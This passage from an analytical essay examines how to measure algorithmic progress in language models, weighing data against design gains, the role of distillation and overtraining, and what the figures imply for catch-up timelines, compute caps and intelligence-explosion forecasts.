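That total is an extrapolation over roughly five orders of magnitude, and it has already changed once. In the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930 and attributed close to 90% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent changes. The text of the latest revision gives 3,360 and 88%, though its abstract still has the larger total. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the losses held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. The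 conclusion that most of the gain depends on scale is more secure than the estimate of how large the gain is.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favored developers with large budgets. This is compatible with the rapid improvement of small models, because a model that takes little compute to run can still take a lot to train. Training Gemma 3 4B took seven times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain. Its developers got the full benefit of the Transformer, as did the developers of every other model in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

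The change from LSTMs to Transformers can't explain why a small model from 2025 beats a larger one from 2024, because both are Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues use a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models to show how much the choice of baseline matters. The series' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% each year, while its advantage over dense Transformers stays at a factor of 2. The improvement of recent small models over slightly older ones must therefore come mostly from something these experiments held constant or left out.

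### Data or design

One candidate is training data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is that Qwen3 is far more capable than Llama 2 despite having almost the same design. He thinks this is mostly because developers have replaced random web pages with text aimed at the skills they want, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Llama 2 may still contain more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but this isn't tested. He compares the newer approach to preparing a child obsessively for one exam.

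Millidge bases the claim on experience in the field and admits that, without detailed evidence, it is "theoretically just vibes". He makes exceptions for reinforcement learning with checkable answers and a few other methods. He proposes settling the question by training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

Patel and Han took one public model recipe (the network's design, optimizer and training settings) and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and OpenWebText and ending with OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of recipe and text at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, choosing the compute-optimal model size each time. Loss isn't comparable across different texts, so they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice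 questions.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7. The yearly gains are 1.51-fold for data and 1.24-fold for recipes.

These factors overlap too. Patel and Han report that changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains, 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from the recipe, would give 44-fold. A developer who had already adopted the new recipe would therefore gain only about fourfold from the new data, and one who already had the new data would gain only about 1.2-fold from the new recipe. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent because their sum accounts for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but the effects on compute are not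 independent here. Data contributes more in either order, though how much more depends on which change is counted first.

The choice of tests probably makes the gains from data look larger as well. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this partly to the benchmarks, which consist of ordinary English prose. UltraFineWeb's developers selected pages with a classifier trained to predict which would improve a model's performance. Some of the 12-fold gain may therefore come from a closer match to the tests. Millidge would not object, since he defines good data as data suited to the tasks people care about, but such a gain is weaker evidence of improvement on other tasks.

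The experiment supports Millidge on the direction of the effect, but it is a weaker test of his larger claim about models from the past few years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a compute-optimal model has roughly 300 million parameters and trains on about 6 billion tokens. Gemma 3 4B used nearly 10,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han also used neither synthetic data nor text written by paid experts, the two kinds of data that Millidge emphasizes. Most of their datasets are different selections from the same web crawl.

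They suspect that careful selection matters less for larger models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good. A heavily overtrained model also needs so much text that a strict filter would force it to repeat the same pages many times. If they are right, gains from filtering are largest in small models with short training runs. For larger runs, Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets by Li and colleagues (2024) at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another. Li and colleagues claim a tenfold gain for their new collection, so a large effect at that scale is possible.

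Recipes probably matter more than a factor of 3.7 suggests. Patel and Han point out that many design changes were meant to keep very large training runs stable or make long texts practical to process, neither of which helps a tiny model much. They also tested only published recipes. In a discussion of Byrnes's post, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critic notes that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, was better than two open model families from 2023, and thinks the open projects were behind. Public recipes may therefore lag behind what the leading companies know, although Gopher's advantage could also have come from its data.

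The two sets of experiments are easy to misread together. Readers of Millidge's post noticed that Gundlach and colleagues' original figure of 6,930 left only a factor of about 3 unexplained out of Ho and colleagues' 22,000, and asked whether data could have contributed more than that. A coauthor replied that the paper doesn't claim data fills the remainder. Both figures are based on loss, which is a poor way to compare datasets because better data can raise benchmark scores a great deal without lowering the loss on ordinary web text.

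### What could explain the rest

The yearly gain in Patel and Han's experiment was 1.57-fold, far below Ho's best guess of tenfold for all training methods. Most of MIRI's trend lines are steeper than Ho's estimate. Ho himself finds the larger figures strange. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs and came out almost six years apart, but tenfold yearly gains would make the newer model nearly a million times as efficient.

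The table collects the gains that researchers have measured or estimated for particular changes.

| Change | Gain in training efficiency | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Four updates to the original Transformer | 1.3-fold | 3.6 million parameters, measured by loss |
| Public recipes, 2019 to 2025 | 3.7-fold | 10¹⁹ FLOP, easy benchmarks |
| Public web data, 2019 to 2025 | 12-fold | The same |
| Both together | About 15-fold | The same |
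| A strong teacher's probabilities | Up to about 2.5-fold, falling to nothing | Apple formula, students of 1 billion parameters or more, teacher's compute left out |
| Training models to reason | Roughly 10-fold | Early reasoning models, on science and mathematics |

The last estimate, for the gain from reasoning, comes from Ho and Berg (2025). Gundlach and colleagues cite their work but warn that reasoning also makes models much more expensive to run. If developers took two years to get all of this one-time gain, it would contribute about threefold a year, or about fivefold a year when combined with better recipes and web data. That is within Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold. But the estimate applies to tests on which reasoning helps, and the gain isn't confined to small models, since developers first trained large models to reason and often passed the ability on by distillation.

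Longer training widens the gap in training compute, although it helps explain why models have become so capable for their size. After correction for overtraining, the step from Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen3-8B was a twofold gain in seven and a half months. At the rate in Patel and Han's experiment, public recipes and web data would account for a factor of 1.3 over that period. The remaining factor of 1.5 could come from text generated by Qwen2.5 models, from better private data or methods, or from errors in the formula.

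Matching a teacher's probabilities also probably doesn't explain most of the gap in heavily overtrained models, where the Apple formula predicts almost no benefit. Teacher-written text is a better candidate, particularly for mathematics and code, but none of these experiments measures its contribution. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2's benchmark scores for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning methods, 2.5-fold better use of the chips and 8-fold better data. He chose these numbers to show that his account was plausible, and didn't measure them.

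A direct test would add model-written text to Patel and Han's design. Researchers could train models with an old and a new recipe on old and new web text, run each combination with and without text from a larger model, and record the compute used to generate that text. At 10²² FLOP per run, the eight runs would take 8 × 10²² FLOP, slightly less than Google used to train Gemma 3 4B, though tuning and repeated runs would add to that.

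## Whether the gains count as algorithmic progress

Researchers who agree on how much compute a student and its teacher took can still disagree about whether the student is evidence of algorithmic progress. Aaron Scher includes distilled models in his trend lines, while Anson Ho and his coauthors leave them out of their main estimate. A third option is to count better distillation methods but not better teachers.

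### Counting distilled models

Scher wants to measure how little compute developers need to reproduce an existing capability. He calls it unprincipled to exclude distilled models from that measure, because later developers will by default have access to earlier models. They can train on an earlier model's probabilities or text, or use it to help with research and engineering. Nobody counts a coding assistant's compute against the efficiency of the model it helped to build, so it seems arbitrary to count a teacher model's.

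Imitating a teacher helps a student model mainly up to the teacher's level, while a coding assistant can help developers go beyond the assistant's own level. This difference doesn't affect Scher's question, which is about capabilities that somebody has already reached.

His argument does depend on access to a teacher model, and he acknowledges this by mentioning a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. Outsiders can learn from a closed model only through the text it produces. Anthropic and OpenAI hide much of the reasoning that comes before an answer, which would be some of the most useful text for training a student model.

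Providers' terms restrict the use of even the text they do show. A new version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has an effective date of November 20. According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), customers may not use OpenAI's models to create training data, tasks or reinforcement-learning environments for a competing model. They also may not use the models to score, rank, correct or filter such data, or pay someone else to do so.

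Providers have little legal protection beyond their terms of service. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, explains that American copyright law requires a human author, so it doesn't cover a model's answers. The terms bind only the customer who accepted them, so a developer who buys collected answers from a data broker may not have broken any contract.

A provider can also stop supplying a customer altogether. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 28, 2026), OpenAI said it would wind down its contract with Cursor, a coding tool, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It proposed a shutoff date of November 12, eleven weeks later, and said it wouldn't supply future models in the meantime. SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops Grok. The announcement doesn't mention distillation, but it shows how quickly a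 company can lose access to a closed model after a rival buys it.

Many developers have found ways around these barriers. A Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, published in Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation from American models had become mainstream in Chinese industry. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that developers reached Claude through resellers and fraudulent accounts, although the company doesn't sell access in China.

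However, access may be narrowing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning. Both figures come from Anthropic, which can't count extraction it doesn't detect.

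If Anthropic is right and other providers do the same, catch-up progress could slow down even if nobody's methods got worse. A trend that includes distilled models therefore measures how capabilities spread, which depends on company policy as well as algorithms. Scher is right to include them for his question, but only when the developer trying to catch up could use the same teacher or one as good. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and repeat what DeepSeek did with its students. But GPT-4o generated much of Phi-4's training text, so a competitor of OpenAI can't repeat Microsoft's work in the same way without breaking OpenAI's terms.

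### Leaving distilled models out

Ho and colleagues model how capability (q) depends on the compute in a model's final training run (C) as q = k × ln C + b. They estimate k, the gain in capability from more compute, by comparing models of different sizes in the same family. Compute from a teacher distorts the relationship between capability and final-run compute.

Suppose a family's smallest model took 10²² FLOP to train, its largest took 10²⁴, and the true value of k is 0.168. If the developer distills only the smallest model, and it performs as though it had been trained with 2.5 times as much compute, the capability gap between the two models narrows and the estimate of k drops to 0.135. With b rising by 0.297 a year, distilling that one model raises the estimated yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability from 6-fold to 9-fold.

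The Llama 3.1 family fits this pattern, with a k of only 0.12, but Ho and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, Meta didn't distill the smaller models in the family.

Excluding distilled models is therefore reasonable in principle but very hard to do well, because developers often don't say whether they used a teacher model. Researchers would also need to know about all the ways one model can contribute to another's training without writing any of its text. OpenAI's new policy lists many of these, including setting problems, grading answers and deciding which web pages to keep.

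A strict rule that excludes any model whose training involved another model would leave almost no recent models to study. Of the ten small models compared earlier, only Llama 3 8B had no teacher, and its developers still used Llama 2 to help filter the training text. Newer web datasets also contain a lot of model-written text. A lenient rule that excludes only models with a known teacher would favor developers who don't disclose their methods.

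Ho and colleagues estimate progress at 5-fold a year with distilled models and 6-fold without them, but these estimates are too uncertain to show whether excluding distilled models made any difference. It would be better to keep these models and add the teacher's compute to theirs wherever someone can estimate it. This would barely change the compute count of a model that used a teacher to filter a few web pages, but would greatly increase that of a model trained on trillions of teacher-written tokens.

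### Counting the method but not the teacher

Inventing distillation was surely algorithmic progress, and so is finding a better way to do it. But when a developer applies the same method with a better teacher, the student may improve only because someone used more compute to train the teacher.

Experiments can separate the effect of the distillation method from the effect of the teacher by changing one at a time. Anshumann and colleagues kept the teacher the same and changed only which of its probabilities they stored, so all of the student's improvement came from the method.

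The opposite case uses the Apple formula from Busbridge and colleagues, with a 1-billion-parameter student trained on 20 billion tokens. Both teachers in the table are compute-optimal, and the method is the same.

| Teacher's parameters | Compute to train the teacher (FLOP) | Student's loss | Tokens the student would need without a teacher | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 6.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.317 | 36 billion | 1.8-fold |
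| 8.6 billion | 7.5 × 10²¹ | 2.277 | 58 billion | 2.9-fold |

The developer used a teacher that took eleven times as much compute to train. An analyst who looked only at the student's training compute would miss this and conclude that distillation had become 1.6 times as efficient.

In practice, teacher models also improve because of better methods, so some of what students gain from them comes from algorithmic progress. But that progress is already counted in the teacher's results. Counting it again for each student would make a single discovery look like several.

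Synthetic data is harder to classify. In a post on algorithmic progress, Steven Byrnes separated improvements in training data from improvements in learning algorithms. A commenter argued that synthetic data belongs with the algorithms because better algorithms produce better synthetic data, and gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Byrnes replied that he had clarified what his category covered and hadn't meant to suggest that improvements outside it don't count.

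The commenter also pointed out that the problems developers write for reinforcement learning would be useless without the training method, so it is hard to say which contributed more. Another commenter similarly noted that a program picked the web pages in FineWeb-Edu, so even a better selection of human writing is partly the work of an algorithm.

They are right that the line between data and algorithms is blurry, but the source of the compute matters more for measuring efficiency. AlphaGo Zero generated its own games during training, so an analyst can count all of that compute in its total. Phi-4's total doesn't include the compute used to train GPT-4o. Microsoft may have found a better way to turn a large model's knowledge into training text, which would be progress, but its results also depend on compute that OpenAI had already used.

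The first commenter came to attribute the gains from better teachers largely to data, but thought that training on reasoning traces might count as an algorithmic improvement. That seems right for first teaching small models to reason. It is less convincing for later students that learn in the same way from a stronger reasoning model.

This third approach gives the most sensible definition of progress in methods, but nobody can apply it to a list of released models. It requires controlled experiments that keep the teacher fixed, which developers seldom publish.

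### Overtraining as a choice on a known curve

Overtraining doesn't need compute from another model, so the arguments about teacher models don't apply to it. But it's unclear whether developers who overtrain have discovered anything. The Chinchilla formula has been public since 2022, so a developer who trains a smaller model on more text is choosing a different point on a known curve.

Researchers count the Chinchilla result as algorithmic progress, even though, like overtraining, it changed only the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that switching from an earlier OpenAI rule to the Chinchilla ratio gives no gain for training runs of about 10²⁰ FLOP and a gain of tenfold or more for the largest runs.

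The two cases differ in what developers knew. Before Chinchilla, they were trying to get the lowest loss for their training compute but misjudged how to divide it between model size and data. Developers who overtrain today know that a larger model trained on less data would reach a lower loss with the same compute, but they accept the higher loss to make the model cheaper to use.

How these gains affect measured progress depends on the metric. In an example from Sardana and colleagues, a 13.6-billion-parameter model serves 10 trillion tokens and matches the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters.

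| Measure | Effect of choosing the smaller model |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.29 times as much |
| Parameters | 2.2 times fewer |
| Training and serving compute together | 1.4 times less |

The developer uses the same learning algorithm and the same kind of text in both cases, but overtraining also relies on things developers had to learn: that small models keep improving far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, and how to account for serving when choosing a model's size. That knowledge can reasonably be called progress, but in this example it accounts for at most the 1.4-fold saving in total compute. Growing demand also makes smaller models worthwhile, even without new research.

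Analysts who want to measure improvements in methods should estimate how much training compute a compute-optimal model would have needed to match the overtrained one, and use that figure in place of the overtrained model's actual training compute. They shouldn't make this correction when measuring what it costs to run a model, because the overtrained model really is cheaper to run.

### Which measure to use

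Whether to count a distilled or overtrained model depends on what someone wants to predict. The yearly gains in this table come from studies discussed earlier, except for the 1.9-fold figure, which is from Forethought.

| Question | What to measure | Distilled models | Overtrained models | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon can others reproduce a capability? | Least training compute of any model that has it | Include if the follower could use such a teacher | Convert to compute-optimal training | 10-fold (2 to 50) or 20-fold (2 to 200) |
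| How fast would the best models improve with compute held fixed? | Best capability for a fixed total budget | Include only with the teacher's compute in the budget | Convert to compute-optimal training | 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold, without post-training |
| What will users pay? | Price of completing a task | Include | Make no correction | 5-fold to 13-fold for the cheapest models |

The 10-fold and 20-fold figures are Ho's and Scher's overall guesses, and neither corrects for overtraining. They are still more useful for predicting when others will catch up than the older figure of threefold a year, which covers only pre-training. Suppose the first model with some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a regulator wants to know when a developer with 10²⁴ will be able to match it. That would take 4.2 years at threefold a year but only a year and a half at 20-fold, so a regulator who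 used the lower figure could be caught unprepared.

If the original model is closed and its owner prevents distillation, the wait would probably be longer than the 20-fold figure implies, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much longer.

Catch-up rates are a bad guide to how fast the best models would improve with fixed compute. Over three years, a 20-fold annual gain would make training 8,000 times as efficient, while a 1.9-fold annual gain would make it about 7 times as efficient. The 20-fold rate includes savings that help developers match existing models but not surpass them.

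Forethought uses Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with older and newer designs to calculate the effect of holding compute constant. With the actual growth in compute, training efficiency rose by a factor of 21,400 from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen by a factor of 155, doubling about every 13 months. The 1.9-fold figure comes from this calculation.

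The estimate is rough and may be too high for recent years, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. On the other hand, it leaves out post-training and assumes that mixture-of-experts designs only double efficiency. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold at larger scales. It also warns that the past may not be a good guide, since larger training runs could make it possible to use algorithms that don't work at today's scale.

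The choice of figure matters a great deal in the debate over a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do AI research improve themselves at an accelerating rate without more computing power. As Ho explains in Epoch AI's newsletter, the usual models depend on a number r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies training efficiency by 2^r, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.

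Some estimates of r assume that training efficiency has grown threefold a year. For the same amount of research effort, r is proportional to the logarithm of that growth factor. If efficiency had really grown tenfold a year, an estimate of 1.2 would rise to 2.5, which implies an explosion. If it had grown 1.9-fold, the estimate would fall to 0.7, which implies that progress would fizzle out.

Ho makes the upward correction because his best guess for software progress is tenfold. But that guess is based partly on catch-up trends, so it probably overstates what researchers could achieve at the frontier. He also argues that the usual models leave out how much past progress depended on larger training runs, and that including this would lower r. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before looking into the question.

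Both rates matter for a limit on training compute. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. At that rate, a cap looks weak unless governments also restrict research on algorithms. Forethought replies that progress under a cap would be slower than threefold a year, so the cap would work better than the proposal suggests.

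This reply doesn't account for the models that developers have already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could distill from them without exceeding the cap, so small models might keep catching up quickly until they approached the level of the best available teacher. The slower rate would apply only after that. A commenter on Scher's post found this dependence on teachers somewhat reassuring, because if cheap models get their abilities by distillation, nobody can make a cheap copy of a new capability until someone has paid to train a large model that has it.

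For users, the right measure is the price of completing a task, regardless of who paid for the teacher or the extra training. Training compute can be a misleading guide to that price, because an overtrained model takes more compute to train than an equally capable compute-optimal model but costs less to run. Its lower price doesn't show that developers have learned to train models more efficiently.

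The right measure also depends on the buyer. The 5-fold to 13-fold figures suit someone who will switch to whichever model is cheapest for the job. Zhu's figure of 1.7-fold a year is closer to what someone buying across the whole market experiences, although it measures price per token, not per task.

Scher largely ignores running costs in his estimate because he is mainly concerned with catastrophic misuse. He cites a study in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each, which few attackers would find too expensive. His critic answered that current models are still far from catastrophically dangerous, and that running costs matter for the ordinary work people use them for today. For that work, a model that is cheap to train but must reason at great length may not be a cheap substitute for the model it matches.
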